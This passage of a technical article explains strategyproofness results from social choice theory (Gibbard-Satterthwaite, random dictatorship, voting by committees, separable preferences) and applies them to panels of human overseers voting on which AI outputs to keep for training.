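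The smaller rule therefore has a dictator. If the dictator is one of overseers 3 to n, that person also dictates the original rule. Otherwise, the shared ballot is the dictator. In that case, fixing the reports of overseers 3 to n leaves a rule for overseers 1 and 2, and one of them dictates it by the two-overseer proof.

It remains to show that the same overseer dictates the output no matter what the others report. Suppose overseer 3 could transfer control from overseer 1 to overseer 2 by changing their ranking. The change must reverse the order of some pair of outputs, say from A over B to B over A. Let overseer 1 rank B first and overseer 2 rank A first. The rule then selects B before the change and A after it. An overseer 3 who truly holds the earlier ranking prefers A and can get it by reporting the later one, which contradicts the assumption that the rule is strategyproof.

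### What happens without each premise

With only two outputs, the theorem fails, because no third output links one conflict to another. For example, a truthful rule for two overseers can select A unless both prefer B, so whichever overseer wants A wins a disagreement. Majority rule with an odd number of overseers is also truthful, since voting for an output never hurts its chances. So are rules with other thresholds, such as requiring two-thirds support for B. A rule that selects A when an odd number of people vote for it is not truthful, because an extra vote for A can make it lose. *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) identifies majority rule as the only voting rule that is strategyproof and meets five other conditions, including equal treatment of voters and of options.

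Breaking a larger choice into a series of majority votes brings back the incentive to misreport. Suppose three overseers have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and they vote first on A against B and then on the winner against C. If everyone is honest, A beats B and then loses to C, which the first overseer ranks last. If that overseer instead votes for B in the first round, B beats A and then C. The theorem applies because the procedure as a whole has three possible results, even though each vote is between two outputs.

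Requiring the rule to be onto excludes rules that can select only some of the outputs, including constant rules, which ignore everybody's rankings. For example, if a developer picks A and B in advance and holds a majority vote between them, nobody can gain by lying and there is no dictator, but C loses even if every overseer ranks it first. The theorem can be stated without this requirement by counting only the outputs that can win. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, does this: a rule that selects one output from rankings, without using chance, is manipulable, or has at most two possible results, or always gives one person their favorite among the possible results. So if a developer removes unsafe answers before a vote, the theorem still holds for the remaining answers if there are at least three and each of them can win.

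Many critics have objected to the premise that the rule is deterministic and always selects exactly one output because, as Lederer explains, no deterministic rule can choose between A and B fairly if half the overseers prefer A and the other half prefer B. A rule might instead report a tie or select a set of outputs. Gibbard replies that if the rule reports a tie, nobody can say whether a lie helps an overseer without knowing how the developer will break the tie. If the developer tosses a coin, the result is a lottery, and the question becomes which lotteries are safe from manipulation.

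The proof also requires that overseers can hold any ranking. Suppose A, B and C are a short, a medium and a long answer, and nobody ranks the medium one last. That rules out ACB and CAB. A still wins at (ABC, BCA) because overseer 1 wins the conflict between A and B. But the proof extended that result to other profiles by moving B to the bottom of both rankings, and no overseer can now report a ranking with B last. Restricting the rankings in this way does permit truthful rules without a dictator.

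Gibbard shows that the theorem still holds when overseers may report that they are indifferent between outputs. If the dictator likes two outputs equally, though, another overseer, whom Gibbard calls the "prime henchman", can choose between them.

The last premise is that honesty must be best whatever the others report. This strict requirement matters even though overseers rarely know how the others will report, because people act on rough guesses. Lederer cites an estimate that at least 10 percent of voters in the United Kingdom's 2019 general election backed a party other than their favorite because they thought that party had a better chance.

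Blin and Satterthwaite (1977), in *On Preferences, Beliefs, and Manipulation within Voting Situations*, show that under every procedure without a dictator, a voter's best vote sometimes depends on what they believe about other people's preferences. One voter can therefore also manipulate another's vote by misleading them about what everyone else wants. For example, an overseer who spreads a false rumor that C is about to win could lead A's supporters to vote for B to stop C.

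A weaker premise requires honesty to be best only on average, given an overseer's beliefs. In *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*, Leung, Lui and Pass (2018) consider overseers who believe everyone else's rankings are independent draws from one common distribution. They describe a 2011 result by Andrew McLennan for rules that treat all overseers alike and never select an output when everyone prefers some other one. With three or more outputs, if honesty is best on average for every such distribution, the rule must pick one overseer at random and select that person's favorite. No deterministic rule does this when overseers disagree, so even the weaker premise excludes every deterministic rule of this kind. More rules qualify under looser standards that permit small gains from misreporting or assume more about beliefs.

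The profiles in which an overseer can gain by lying may be rare, so the theorem doesn't imply that lying usually helps. Lederer cites results for several voting rules under which, with many voters, a lone voter is unlikely to be able to change the outcome to their advantage, but a small panel of overseers lacks this protection.

### Scores and ratings do not escape the theorem

A common objection is that the theorem concerns rankings, which don't show how strongly an overseer prefers one output to another. Two overseers may both report ABC even though one loves A and only tolerates B while the other finds them almost equally good. Perhaps a rule that asked for scores out of 10 could use this extra information to make honest reporting in each overseer's interest.

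Asking overseers for scores instead of rankings can't help a deterministic rule avoid the theorem, and it gives them more ways to lie. Suppose two possible overseers have the same ranking but different scores, and everyone else's reports are fixed. If honest reports would give the first overseer x and the second a different output y, both would agree on which is better, and the one who gets the worse output would gain by submitting the other's scores. So if overseers can never gain by lying, the rule must select the same output for both, which means it ignores everything in the scores except the ranking.

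This argument assumes that overseers have true scores to report. With other kinds of ballot, it may not be clear what counts as honest. Suppose overseers give each answer a thumbs-up or nothing, and the answer with the most thumbs-up wins. Someone with the ranking ABC could approve only A, or both A and B, and neither would be a lie. But their best choice depends on how the other overseers vote. If A and B are close to tied for the lead, they should approve only A. If A is far behind and B and C are close, they should approve B too.

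Gibbard covered all these cases at once by proving a more general theorem in 1973. He defined a game form as any procedure in which each person chooses from a set of actions and their choices together determine a result, with no role for chance. An action might be a ranking, a list of scores, a set of thumbs-up or a complete plan for voting over several rounds. A game form is straightforward if everyone, whatever their preferences, has an action that is best for them no matter what the others do. This definition doesn't depend on the idea of honesty, so it applies even when nobody can tell which ballot is sincere.

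The general theorem is that every straightforward game form with at least three possible results has a dictator, someone who can bring about any of those results by choosing the right action. Gibbard first used the construction behind the revelation principle to turn the game form into a strategyproof rule that asks only for rankings. He then turned this rule into a group ranking and applied Arrow's theorem. An overseer who approves answers with thumbs-up has no action that is always best. Any other deterministic system with at least three possible results and no dictator also leaves someone having to guess what the others will do.

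### Rules that use chance

A randomized rule assigns each profile a lottery, which is a list of probabilities for the outputs. A ranking of outputs doesn't determine preferences between lotteries, since someone who ranks the outputs ABC might or might not prefer getting B for certain to an even chance of A or C. Gibbard therefore gave overseers numerical utilities in his 1977 paper. He counted a randomized rule as strategyproof only if an honest ranking gives an overseer at least as high an expected utility as any lie, for all utilities that fit their true ranking.

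Under this definition, if a rule is strategyproof and an overseer swaps two outputs that are next to each other in their ranking, probability can move only from the output that falls to the one that rises. If swapping B and C also changed the probability of A, an overseer who cares a great deal about A, and hardly at all about the difference between B and C, would have a reason to misreport their order. Conversely, a randomized rule that satisfies this condition for every such swap is strategyproof.

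A randomized version of the Borda count, described by Lederer, is strategyproof. It selects each output with probability proportional to its Borda score. With three overseers reporting ABC and two reporting BCA, the scores are 6, 7 and 2, so the rule selects A with probability 6/15, B with 7/15 and C with 2/15. Under the ordinary Borda count, an ABC overseer gains by reporting ACB. Under the randomized rule, the same lie moves 1/15 of the probability from B to C and leaves A's probability unchanged, which makes the overseer worse off because they prefer B to C.

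The drawback is that C wins 2 times in 15, although all five overseers prefer B to it. By Gibbard's 1977 theorem, every strategyproof randomized rule has similar defects. Each is a probability mixture of simpler rules, meaning that it picks one of them at random, with probabilities that don't depend on anyone's report. Each simpler rule is either what Gibbard called unilateral, where a single overseer's ballot determines the result, or what he called duple, where only two fixed outputs can ever win.

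The randomized Borda count fits this description. It is equivalent to drawing a pair of outputs and an overseer at random, then selecting whichever of the two outputs the overseer prefers. Another example from Gibbard draws a pair of outputs at random and holds a majority vote between them. With the same five overseers, A wins the pairs AB and AC, and B wins BC, so A wins two times in three and B one time in three. But even if all five overseers reported ABC, B would win whenever the pair drawn was BC.

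Gibbard called his own examples unattractive. His theorem also rules out methods that use the votes to find the best few alternatives in a reasonable way and then choose among those by lot, whenever the first stage depends on the votes in a way that no mixture the theorem allows could reproduce. He noted that people might have hoped for such methods.

Having overseers report scores doesn't help either. Lederer credits Aanund Hylland with extending the lottery results in 1980 to rules that take numerical utilities as input. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, analyzed procedures that combine chance with any finite set of actions, again by asking whether only one person can influence the result and whether only two outputs can win.

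### Random dictatorship

Most developers would want at least to avoid selecting an answer when every overseer prefers the same alternative to it. Gibbard credits Hugo Sonnenschein with showing what this requires. With three or more outputs, if a strategyproof rule never selects an output that everyone ranks below some other one, the rule must be a mixture of dictatorships. It draws one overseer, with fixed probabilities, and selects that person's favorite. If each overseer has the same chance, the rule is a uniform random dictatorship, and an output's probability is the share of overseers who rank it first:

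Pr(x) = (number of overseers who rank x first) / n.

An overseer gains nothing by lying under this rule. If the draw picks someone else, the overseer's report makes no difference, and if it picks them, they get whatever they ranked first. The rule is also fair in a way that no deterministic rule can be. Every overseer has the same influence before the draw, and when two outputs each have half the support, each wins half the time. If a developer makes a new draw for each of 10,000 prompts, each member of a panel of 100 will decide about 100 of them. Every viewpoint on the panel would then get its share, including a malicious one, so an overseer who wants harmful answers could still choose about 100 of the training examples.

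The main drawback of random dictatorship is that it can't compromise. Suppose five overseers from different political groups are judging six answers to a question about immigration. Each overseer has a different favorite among answers A to E, one that leans toward their own side, and all five rank F, a balanced answer, second. Each overseer's utility is 1 for their favorite, 0.9 for F and 0 for the rest.

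| | Probability of F | Expected utility for each overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0 | 0.2 |
| F for certain | 1 | 0.9 |

Everyone would be far better off with F, but random dictatorship never selects it because nobody ranks it first. An overseer who alone reported F as their favorite would swap a one-in-five chance of a result worth 1 for a one-in-five chance of a result worth 0.9, lowering their expected utility from 0.2 to 0.18. If all five told this lie, each would get 0.9. The ordinary Borda count would select F from honest reports, with 20 points to at most 17 for any other answer, but it also lets overseers gain from some lies.

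The problem remains when overseers have unequal chances of being the dictator. Gibbard shows that whenever at least two overseers have some chance, there are preferences for which everybody would rather have a guaranteed compromise than the lottery. Suppose overseer 1 has a 70 percent chance and ranks the outputs A, B, C, while overseer 2 has a 30 percent chance and ranks them C, B, A. With utilities of 1 for a favorite and 0 for a last choice, the lottery is worth 0.7 to overseer 1 and 0.3 to overseer 2. If B is worth 0.8 to overseer 1 and 0.4 to overseer 2, both prefer B to the lottery. A strategyproof rule that never gives people a lottery when they would all prefer another one must therefore be an ordinary dictatorship, in which the same person always decides.

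Leung and colleagues show that tolerating a very small chance of an output that everyone dislikes gains little, even under the milder requirement that honesty be best on average for overseers who expect independent rankings. They consider rules that treat all voters alike and give each output at least a 1 − ε probability of winning in at least one profile where everyone ranks it first. With three or more outputs, every probability such a rule assigns differs from the one under uniform random dictatorship by at most a constant times ε. For a fixed number of outputs, that constant doesn't grow with the number of voters. In the immigration example, a rule with a tiny ε could give the balanced answer only a tiny chance of winning.

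## Accepting or rejecting each output separately

When a developer filters outputs for training data, any number may pass, so the result is a set of outputs. Two outputs allow four results (both, only A, only B, or neither), and ten allow 1,024. If overseers might rank these sets in any order, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to the sets, so any strategyproof rule that can produce every set is a dictatorship.

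Many of those rankings would be strange, though. Someone who thinks A and B are both good answers wouldn't normally rank the set {A, B} last. If overseers' preferences over sets follow from their opinions of the individual outputs, truthful rules without a dictator exist, and a developer can run one with just thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

### Separable and additive preferences

An overseer has separable preferences if adding a given output always makes a set better or always makes it worse, regardless of what else is in the set. Formally, for every set S and every output x outside S,

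S ∪ {x} ≻ᵢ S exactly when {x} ≻ᵢ ∅,

where ∅ is the empty set, meaning that nothing passes. An output is good for the overseer if they prefer having it alone to having nothing, and bad otherwise. Their favorite set contains all the good outputs and no bad ones. With two outputs, 8 of the 24 possible rankings of the four sets are separable.

Additive preferences are a special case of separable preferences. The overseer assigns a number to each output and prefers the set with the higher total. If A is worth 4, B is worth 2 and C is worth −1, then {A, B} is worth 6, {A, B, C} is worth 5 and {A} is worth 4. Adding C lowers the total by 1 whatever else is in the set, so these preferences are separable.

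With three or more outputs, preferences can be separable without being additive. Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005), in *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, give an example that amounts to this ranking:

{A, B, C} ≻ {B, C} ≻ {A, C} ≻ {A, B} ≻ {A} ≻ {B} ≻ {C} ≻ ∅.

Every output is good here, because adding it always improves the set. The overseer prefers {A} to {B} but prefers {B, C} to {A, C}. Adding up a fixed value for each output can't produce both preferences, because C would raise both totals by the same amount. An overseer might have these preferences if A and C cover the same topic, so that A is worth less once C is in the set but is still worth having.

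Separability fails when outputs are near-duplicates. Suppose A and B are almost identical explanations of photosynthesis. The overseer would like to add either one on its own, but once A is in the training set, adding B would use a little computing time without teaching the model anything new. So they prefer {B} to ∅, but {A} to {A, B}. Separability also fails when outputs are useful only together. For example, a refusal to help poison someone might make a model overcautious unless the training set also includes a helpful answer about storing household chemicals safely.

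### Voting by committees

Salvador Barberà, Hugo Sonnenschein and Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that, when overseers may hold any separable preferences, the onto strategyproof rules are exactly those called voting by committees. The same is true when they may hold any additive preferences.

Under voting by committees, each overseer reports their favorite set of outputs, which amounts to accepting or rejecting each output. Each output x has its own list of winning groups, and x passes if the overseers who accept it form one of them. The list must contain at least one group, and it can't contain the empty group. If a group is on the list, every larger group that includes it must be too, so an extra acceptance never makes an output fail.

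If the rule treats all overseers alike, only the number of acceptances matters. Each output then has a quota q between 1 and n, and it passes if at least q overseers accept it. With five overseers, a quota of 3 is majority vote, a quota of 5 gives everyone a veto, and a quota of 1 lets any overseer admit the output alone. Quotas can differ between outputs, so a developer could require three acceptances for a poem and five for an answer about explosives. A rule can also give some overseers a special role. A medical answer might pass only if the doctor on the panel and at least two others accept it. Dictatorship is the extreme case, in which one particular overseer decides alone whether the output passes.

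To see why no overseer gains by lying, take overseer i and hold everyone else's reports fixed.

1. Each output is now in one of three positions. It passes whatever i reports, it fails whatever i reports, or it passes exactly when i accepts it. It can't pass only when i rejects it, because an extra acceptance never hurts.
2. Overseer i therefore controls only the outputs in the last position, and controls each of them independently of the rest.
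3. If i is honest, the good outputs among these pass and the bad ones fail.
4. Any lie that changes the result must remove some of those good outputs, admit some of the bad ones, or both. By separability, each such change makes the set worse for i, whatever else is in it.

Unlike thumbs-up voting for a single winner, voting by committees therefore gives each overseer a clear honest ballot that is always best.

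By the 1991 theorem, no other onto rule has this property, so a developer can't keep it while linking decisions on different outputs. Suppose three overseers vote on outputs A and B, and the developer wants a varied training set, so B is harder to accept if A passes. A needs two acceptances. B needs two if A fails and three if A passes. Overseers 1 and 2 like both outputs, and overseer 3 likes neither. With honest reports, A passes and B fails. If overseer 1 rejects A, then A fails and B passes with two votes. Overseer 1 gains from this lie if they like B more than A, even though their preferences are separable.

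Assuming more about overseers' preferences doesn't necessarily make more rules strategyproof. *Strategy-proofness on restricted separable domains* (2013) narrows the domain by dividing the candidates, for each voter, into friends, enemies and unbiased candidates. These restrictions add no new strategyproof rules among those that use only each voter's favorite set of candidates.

### When the outputs affect each other's value

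If overseers' preferences are not separable, voting by committees is no longer truthful. Suppose three overseers vote on two near-duplicate answers, A and B, and each answer passes if a majority accepts it. Overseer 1 wants only one of them and slightly prefers A. Overseer 2 wants only B, and overseer 3 wants neither. If overseer 1 honestly accepts only A, each answer gets one vote and neither passes. If overseer 1 accepts only B instead, B passes, which overseer 1 prefers to having neither.

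The result can also be very bad even when everyone is honest. Suppose three overseers vote on A, B and C, which are versions of the same answer. Each overseer has a different favorite, and all of them want exactly one version accepted but would rather have all three than none. Each version gets one vote out of three, so majority voting selects nothing, which is everyone's last choice. *A problem with referendums* describes this kind of failure in votes on several issues, and finds that voting on the issues one after another prevents a result that everyone ranks last. In the example, if A and B have already failed, all three overseers will accept C.

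But voting in sequence gives people new reasons to plan ahead. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains* shows that fully rational voters who know each other's preferences can still end up with a result that all of them rank near the bottom. Changing the order of the votes doesn't always prevent this.

Some of these lies are hard to spot. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2022), in *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules*, call a profitable lie obvious if its best possible result is better than the best from an honest report, or its worst possible result is better than the worst from an honest report. They prove that if overseers may have any preferences over sets, quota rules allow no obvious lies exactly when every quota is between 2 and n − 1. With such quotas, no single overseer's report can rule out any set, so every report has the same best and worst possible results.

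A quota of 1 lacks this protection. Suppose B contains a mistake and A corrects it. An overseer would prefer that neither passes, but thinks the worst result would be for B to pass without A. They can prevent that by accepting A, which guarantees that A passes.

A developer can avoid much of the problem by removing near-duplicates before the vote, but someone then has to decide which version to keep. Overseers can choose between two versions by a truthful majority vote if their preferences are otherwise additive. With three or more versions, they are again choosing one output from several, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies.

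### Truthful votes with results that everyone dislikes

Even when preferences are additive and reports are honest, voting on each output separately can produce a result that is worse for everyone than some alternative. Suppose there are three outputs, and each of three overseers values a different one at 3 and the other two at −1.

| | A | B | C | Value if nothing passes | Value if everything passes |
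|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Overseer 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Overseer 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Acceptances | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |

Under majority voting, each output fails by two votes to one, so nothing passes. All three overseers would prefer everything to pass, because each cares more about the one output they accept than about the two they reject combined. The ballots don't record how much each overseer cares. No overseer can improve the result alone, but if all three agreed to accept every output, each would gain a point.

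Lowering the quota to 1 fixes this example but can still leave every voter worse off in others. *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* (Özkal-Sanver and Sanver, 2003) considers three voters and three proposals, where each voter wants two proposals to pass and opposes the third, and each opposes a different one. Majority vote passes all three, as would a quota of 1. If each voter values the proposals they like at 1 and the one they dislike at −3, everyone ends up with −1 and would prefer that nothing had passed.

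They prove that majority vote on exactly two proposals with an odd number of voters is the only safe rule of this kind that treats voters alike and uses the same procedure for every proposal. If the result is some voter's favorite, no alternative can be better for everyone, because that voter prefers the result to all of them. Otherwise, every voter disagrees with at least one of the decisions. Each of them might care more about that decision than about all the others combined, and then they would all prefer the exact opposite of the result.

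Using different quotas for different outputs doesn't help. An output with quota q can pass with up to n − q overseers against it, or fail with up to q − 1 in favor. These two numbers add up to n − 1, so the larger is at least (n − 1)/2. With three or more outputs and at least two overseers, every overseer can therefore be on the losing side for at least one output, which makes the result nobody's favorite. By the 1991 theorem, every onto strategyproof rule that treats overseers alike uses quotas, so every such rule has this defect. With only two outputs, the two majorities always share at least one member, and the result is that person's favorite.

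How much this matters depends on how strongly overseers feel about different outputs. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver point out that if each overseer cares equally about every decision, majority voting minimizes the total number of disagreements with overseers' favorite sets of outputs, so no alternative can be better for everyone. But that is a strong assumption about their preferences. *Pareto efficiency in multiple referendum* identifies, under mild conditions, the largest family of separable preferences for which majority voting guarantees that no alternative is better for everyone. As the number of issues grows, this family becomes a negligible share of the separable preferences considered. That limits what a developer can guarantee, but doesn't show that bad results are common.

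A majority of voters can also be unhappy with the overall result when everyone cares equally about each decision. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three issues. Two voters accept all three issues, and the other three voters each accept a different single issue. Every issue passes by three votes to two. But the three voters who accepted only one issue each disagree with two of the three decisions, so a majority would prefer that nothing passed. This is known as Anscombe's paradox.

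A developer can check for some safe cases. Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the average majority is at least three-quarters, but in the example it is only 60 percent. If the majority on every single issue is at least three-quarters and voters agree on how important each issue is, Baharav and colleagues show that no other set of decisions would beat the result in a direct vote. Otherwise, checking whether another set would win is computationally hard in general. This condition is most useful for filtering out plainly bad answers, where overseers mostly agree, and least useful for contested political ones.

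### Voting on qualities

A developer who needs one answer, or one policy, might ask overseers to vote separately on each of its qualities, such as whether it should be blunt or gentle, short or long, and with or without sources. If every quality is yes-or-no, an answer corresponds to the set of qualities it has, and the 1991 theorem applies with qualities in place of outputs.

Qualities with more than two levels need a more general result. Le Breton and Sen (1999), in *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability*, consider options that combine one level of each of several components. Preferences are separable if a person's ranking of the levels of one component doesn't depend on the levels of the others. If preferences are strict and separable, and the domain is rich (roughly, if it contains enough different preferences), every strategyproof rule is decomposable. It has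 the form

f(P) = (f₁(P₁), …, f_d(P_d)),

where d is the number of qualities and P₁, for example, lists the overseers' rankings of the levels of the first quality. Each quality has its own strategyproof rule, which ignores what overseers think about the others. *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models* (2023) extends this kind of result to some preferences that satisfy only a weaker version of separability.

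The available truthful rules then depend on the quality being decided. Overseers can choose between blunt and gentle by majority vote. If there are three tones, all of them possible results, and overseers may rank them in any order, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that a truthful rule must let one person decide the tone. A different person could decide the format. Length may allow more truthful rules, because lengths have a natural order and people's preferences are likely to follow it.

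Decomposition also rules out trades between qualities. An overseer who cares a lot about accuracy and little about tone can't give up influence over tone to gain more over accuracy. If a rule allowed this, people would have a reason to exaggerate how much they care.

### When some combinations do not exist

Separate votes work only if the developer can deliver every combination they might produce. Suppose overseers vote on whether an answer to a chemistry question should be detailed and whether it should be safe, and no answer can be both. The answer can then be only detailed, only safe, or neither. An overseer with separable preferences can rank these three results in any order, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies.

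Barberà, Massó and Neme give an example in which a voter benefits from lying. Adapted to AI answers, it has three overseers and two qualities, detailed and safe. Each quality needs the support of all three overseers, and each overseer votes for their favorite among the answers that exist. Overseer 1 would like an answer with both qualities, but none exists, so they rank detailed only first, then safe only, then neither. The other two want safe only. If overseer 1 honestly votes for detail, safety gets two votes and detail gets one, so the answer has neither quality. If overseer 1 votes for safety instead, the answer is safe, and they get their second choice rather than their last.

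Majority voting has the same weakness. If one of the other two overseers wants only safety and the other wants neither safety nor detail, overseer 1's honest vote for detail again produces an answer with neither quality, while a vote for safety produces a safe answer.

Barberà and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If overseers may hold any separable preferences and at least three results are possible, a strategyproof rule must have a dictator unless each quality is either fixed in advance or can vary independently of the others. Limiting how many outputs may pass causes the same problem, because it rules out some sets of outputs.

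The result is less severe for additive preferences. Suppose detail and safety constrain each other as before, but each of the three possible answers can be blunt or gentle. Overseers can still vote on tone, while one person decides detail and safety together. If two linked qualities leave only two possibilities, such as a long answer with sources or a short one without them, overseers can vote on the pair as a single yes-or-no question.

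Even this fails when preferences are separable but not additive. Separability ensures that an overseer who likes detail will like it whatever the other qualities are, but how much safety they would give up for it might still depend on the tone. This doesn't matter when every combination of qualities is available, because the overseer can ask for both detail and safety. If one combination is missing, their best vote on detail and safety may depend on how the vote on tone turns out.

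Stanford University's textbook applies this theory to language models, suggesting that a developer can aggregate helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty independently if annotators' preferences are separable across them. It then warns that separability can fail because a very helpful response might necessarily carry some risk of harm. But this example is mainly about which responses are possible. An overseer who always prefers more help and less harm has separable preferences, even if no response offers the most of both.

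The textbook gives no measurements of how often this happens, and it probably varies a great deal by prompt. A model can write a birthday poem that is short or long, funny or serious, in any combination, but it may be unable to give full instructions for handling a dangerous virus without creating some risk. The condition is also harder to meet when the developer chooses from answers the model has already written. Three yes-or-no qualities make eight combinations, so four sampled answers can't cover them all. The developer could ask the model for the missing combinations, but this works only if such answers are possible.

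Sometimes the developer can restore the condition by excluding some results. If safety is fixed in advance, overseers can vote on tone and length among the safe answers, as long as every combination of tone and length exists among them. In the chemistry example, if all overseers agree that safety is good, none of them would choose an answer with neither quality over a safe one. The developer can then exclude that result and hold a truthful majority vote between the detailed answer and the safe one. The median-based training method of Kleine Buening and colleagues relies on a similar condition on the features that a policy can achieve.

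## Choosing a fixed number of outputs

When overseers accept or reject each output separately, the number accepted depends on the votes. Developers often need a fixed number, such as three answers to show a user or the best 10,000 examples for a training run. A rule that must select exactly k of m outputs can include one output only by leaving out another. An overseer who votes for output C may push output B out of the set, so they have to consider B when deciding how to vote on C.

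This link makes the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem apply again, even if overseers have additive preferences. Approval ballots avoid the problem when overseers care only about how many of their approved outputs are chosen, but these ballots have other limits.

### Two outputs out of three

With three outputs and two places, there are three possible results: {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. Each leaves out one output, so choosing a pair is the same as choosing which output to reject.

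If an overseer has additive preferences, they only have to compare B with C to compare {A, B} with {A, C}, because A counts equally in both pairs. Their ranking of the individual outputs therefore determines their ranking of these two pairs.

| Ranking of outputs | Ranking of pairs | Output they would most like to reject, then next, then last |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | C, B, A |
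| ACB | {A, C}, {A, B}, {B, C} | B, C, A |
| BAC | {A, B}, {B, C}, {A, C} | C, A, B |
| BCA | {B, C}, {A, B}, {A, C} | A, C, B |
| CAB | {A, C}, {B, C}, {A, B} | B, A, C |
| CBA | {B, C}, {A, C}, {A, B} | A, B, C |

All six orderings of the pairs appear in the table, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies with pairs in place of outputs. If every pair can win and no overseer can gain by lying, one overseer always gets their top two outputs. This still holds if every separable preference is allowed, because additive preferences are separable. The argument is the same for any m of at least three when k = m − 1, because the rule then rejects exactly one output and overseers may rank the rejections in any order.

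With only three possible results, the theorem holds only if all six orderings are possible. Aswal, Chatterji and Sen (1999) prove in *Dictatorial Domains* that if one is missing, some strategyproof rule has no dictator. Suppose nobody holds the ranking BAC. Then everyone who likes {A, B} best likes {A, C} second best. One such rule gives overseer 1 their favorite pair unless it is {A, B}, in which case overseer 2 chooses between {A, B} and {A, C}. Overseer 1 sometimes gets their second choice, {A, C}, when they wanted {A, B}, but they could not get {A, B} by lying. The rule is hardly fair, since overseer 1 still decides almost everything.

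### Two outputs out of four

Four outputs form six pairs, which have 720 possible orderings. Most of these can't arise from additive preferences. An overseer who ranks the outputs ABCD must put {A, B} first, {A, C} second, {B, D} fifth and {C, D} last. Only the order of {A, D} and {B, C} can vary. If the outputs are worth 10, 4, 3 and 1, {A, D} is worth 11 and {B, C} is worth 7. If they are worth 10, 9, 8 and 1, {A, D} is still worth 11 but {B, C} is worth 17. Each of the 24 rankings of the outputs therefore allows two orderings of the pairs, for a total of 48.

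Separable preferences allow all 720 rankings of the six pairs. An overseer who thinks every one of the four outputs would harm the model can prefer any single output to any pair and any pair to any set of three, so that adding an output always makes a set worse. These preferences are separable however the overseer ranks the six pairs. The same construction works for any k and m. If overseers may hold any separable preferences, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem therefore applies directly to the sets of size k, as long as there are at least three of them.

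The impossibility doesn't automatically extend to the remaining case, additive preferences, because a rule then has fewer possible lies to guard against. The original theorem doesn't cover this case either, since no additive overseer ranks {A, B} first and {C, D} second.

Aswal and colleagues provide the stronger theorem this case needs, in work that the journal *Economic Theory* published in 2003. They call two results connected if one possible ordering puts them first and second, and another puts them second and first. The possible orderings form a linked domain if someone can list the results so that

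1. the second result on the list is connected to the first, and
2. every later result is connected to at least two results before it.

Every onto strategyproof rule on a linked domain with at least three results is dictatorial. Whether a domain is linked depends only on the top two places in each ordering.

Under additive preferences, two pairs are connected exactly when they share an output. For instance, the ranking ABCD puts {A, B} first and {A, C} second, while ACBD reverses them. In the list {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C}, {A, D}, {B, D}, {C, D}, every pair from the third onward shares an output with at least two earlier ones, so the 48 orderings form a linked domain. Any onto strategyproof rule for choosing two of four outputs therefore has a dictator.

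The proof shows why each new result needs two connections. Suppose there are two overseers, and we already know that overseer 1 can get any of the first three pairs whenever overseer 2's favorite is among them. To extend this to {A, D}, suppose overseer 2 ranks {A, B} first and {A, D} second, while overseer 1 ranks {A, D} first and {A, C} second. If overseer 1 couldn't get {A, D}, they would take {A, C}. But overseer 2 prefers {A, D} to {A, C} and could get it by claiming to rank it first, since both overseers would then report the same favorite. Overseer 2 would gain by lying, so overseer 1 must be able to get {A, D}. Similar steps cover the remaining cases and extend overseer 1's control to the rest of the list.

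Linked domains can be very small. Aswal and colleagues construct one with 4M − 6 orderings of M results, which is 18 of the 720 possible orderings for six results. *Further results on dictatorial domains* (Pramanik, 2015) extends the theorem to domains that satisfy a weaker form of connection.

### What the theorems cover

Barberà and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a fixed number of outputs by a different argument. They divide the outputs into the smallest blocks that a rule can decide independently without ever producing a forbidden set. With additive preferences, any block with more than two possible results must have a dictator. Requiring exactly k of m outputs, with k below m, puts all the outputs in one block, because choosing one more output from one part of the list means choosing one fewer from the rest. With three or more outputs, that block has at least three possible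 results, so it must have a dictator.

| | Any separable preferences | Additive preferences only |
|---|---|---|
| Possible orderings of the pairs from four outputs | All 720 | 48 |
| Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem | Applies directly | Does not apply directly |
| Aswal and colleagues | Prove that there is a dictator | Do not treat this case, but their linked-domain theorem covers it |
| Barberà and colleagues | Prove that there is a dictator | Prove that there is a dictator |

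Aswal and colleagues write that the original theorem can't be used in their voting model because separability restricts preferences. This is right when the size of the set can vary, for example when one or two of three outputs may pass. An overseer who prefers {A} to {A, B} must then prefer {C} to {B, C}. But when the number of outputs is fixed, their own method of constructing separable preferences produces every ordering of the sets of that size.

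Even very mild limits have this effect. Suppose a developer requires at least one output to pass, which rules out only the empty set. Aswal and colleagues prove that with separable preferences, every strategyproof rule that can produce all the other sets is dictatorial. The theorem of Barberà and colleagues implies the same for additive preferences.

### One answer per prompt

A developer can still fix the number of outputs without a dictator by building the sets from separate two-way choices. Suppose the model writes two answers to each of 500 prompts, and an odd number of overseers vote on which answer to keep for each prompt. The result always contains 500 answers. Each prompt is its own block with two possible results, so majority voting is truthful for overseers with additive preferences.

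When a prompt has three or more answers, one person has to decide it, but different people can decide different prompts. In Lambert's example with five prompts, a developer who keeps the best answer to each could assign each prompt to a different overseer. A developer who keeps the best five answers overall would need a single overseer to choose all five, if any five can win and honest reporting must always be an overseer's best strategy.

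Voting by prompt fails for some separable preferences that aren't additive. Suppose A and B answer one prompt, and C and D answer another. A and C are formal, B and D are casual, and an overseer wants a consistent style. They rank the results, from best to worst, {A, C}, {B, D}, {A, D}, {B, C}. If D will win on the other prompt, they should vote for B, even though A belongs to their favorite pair.

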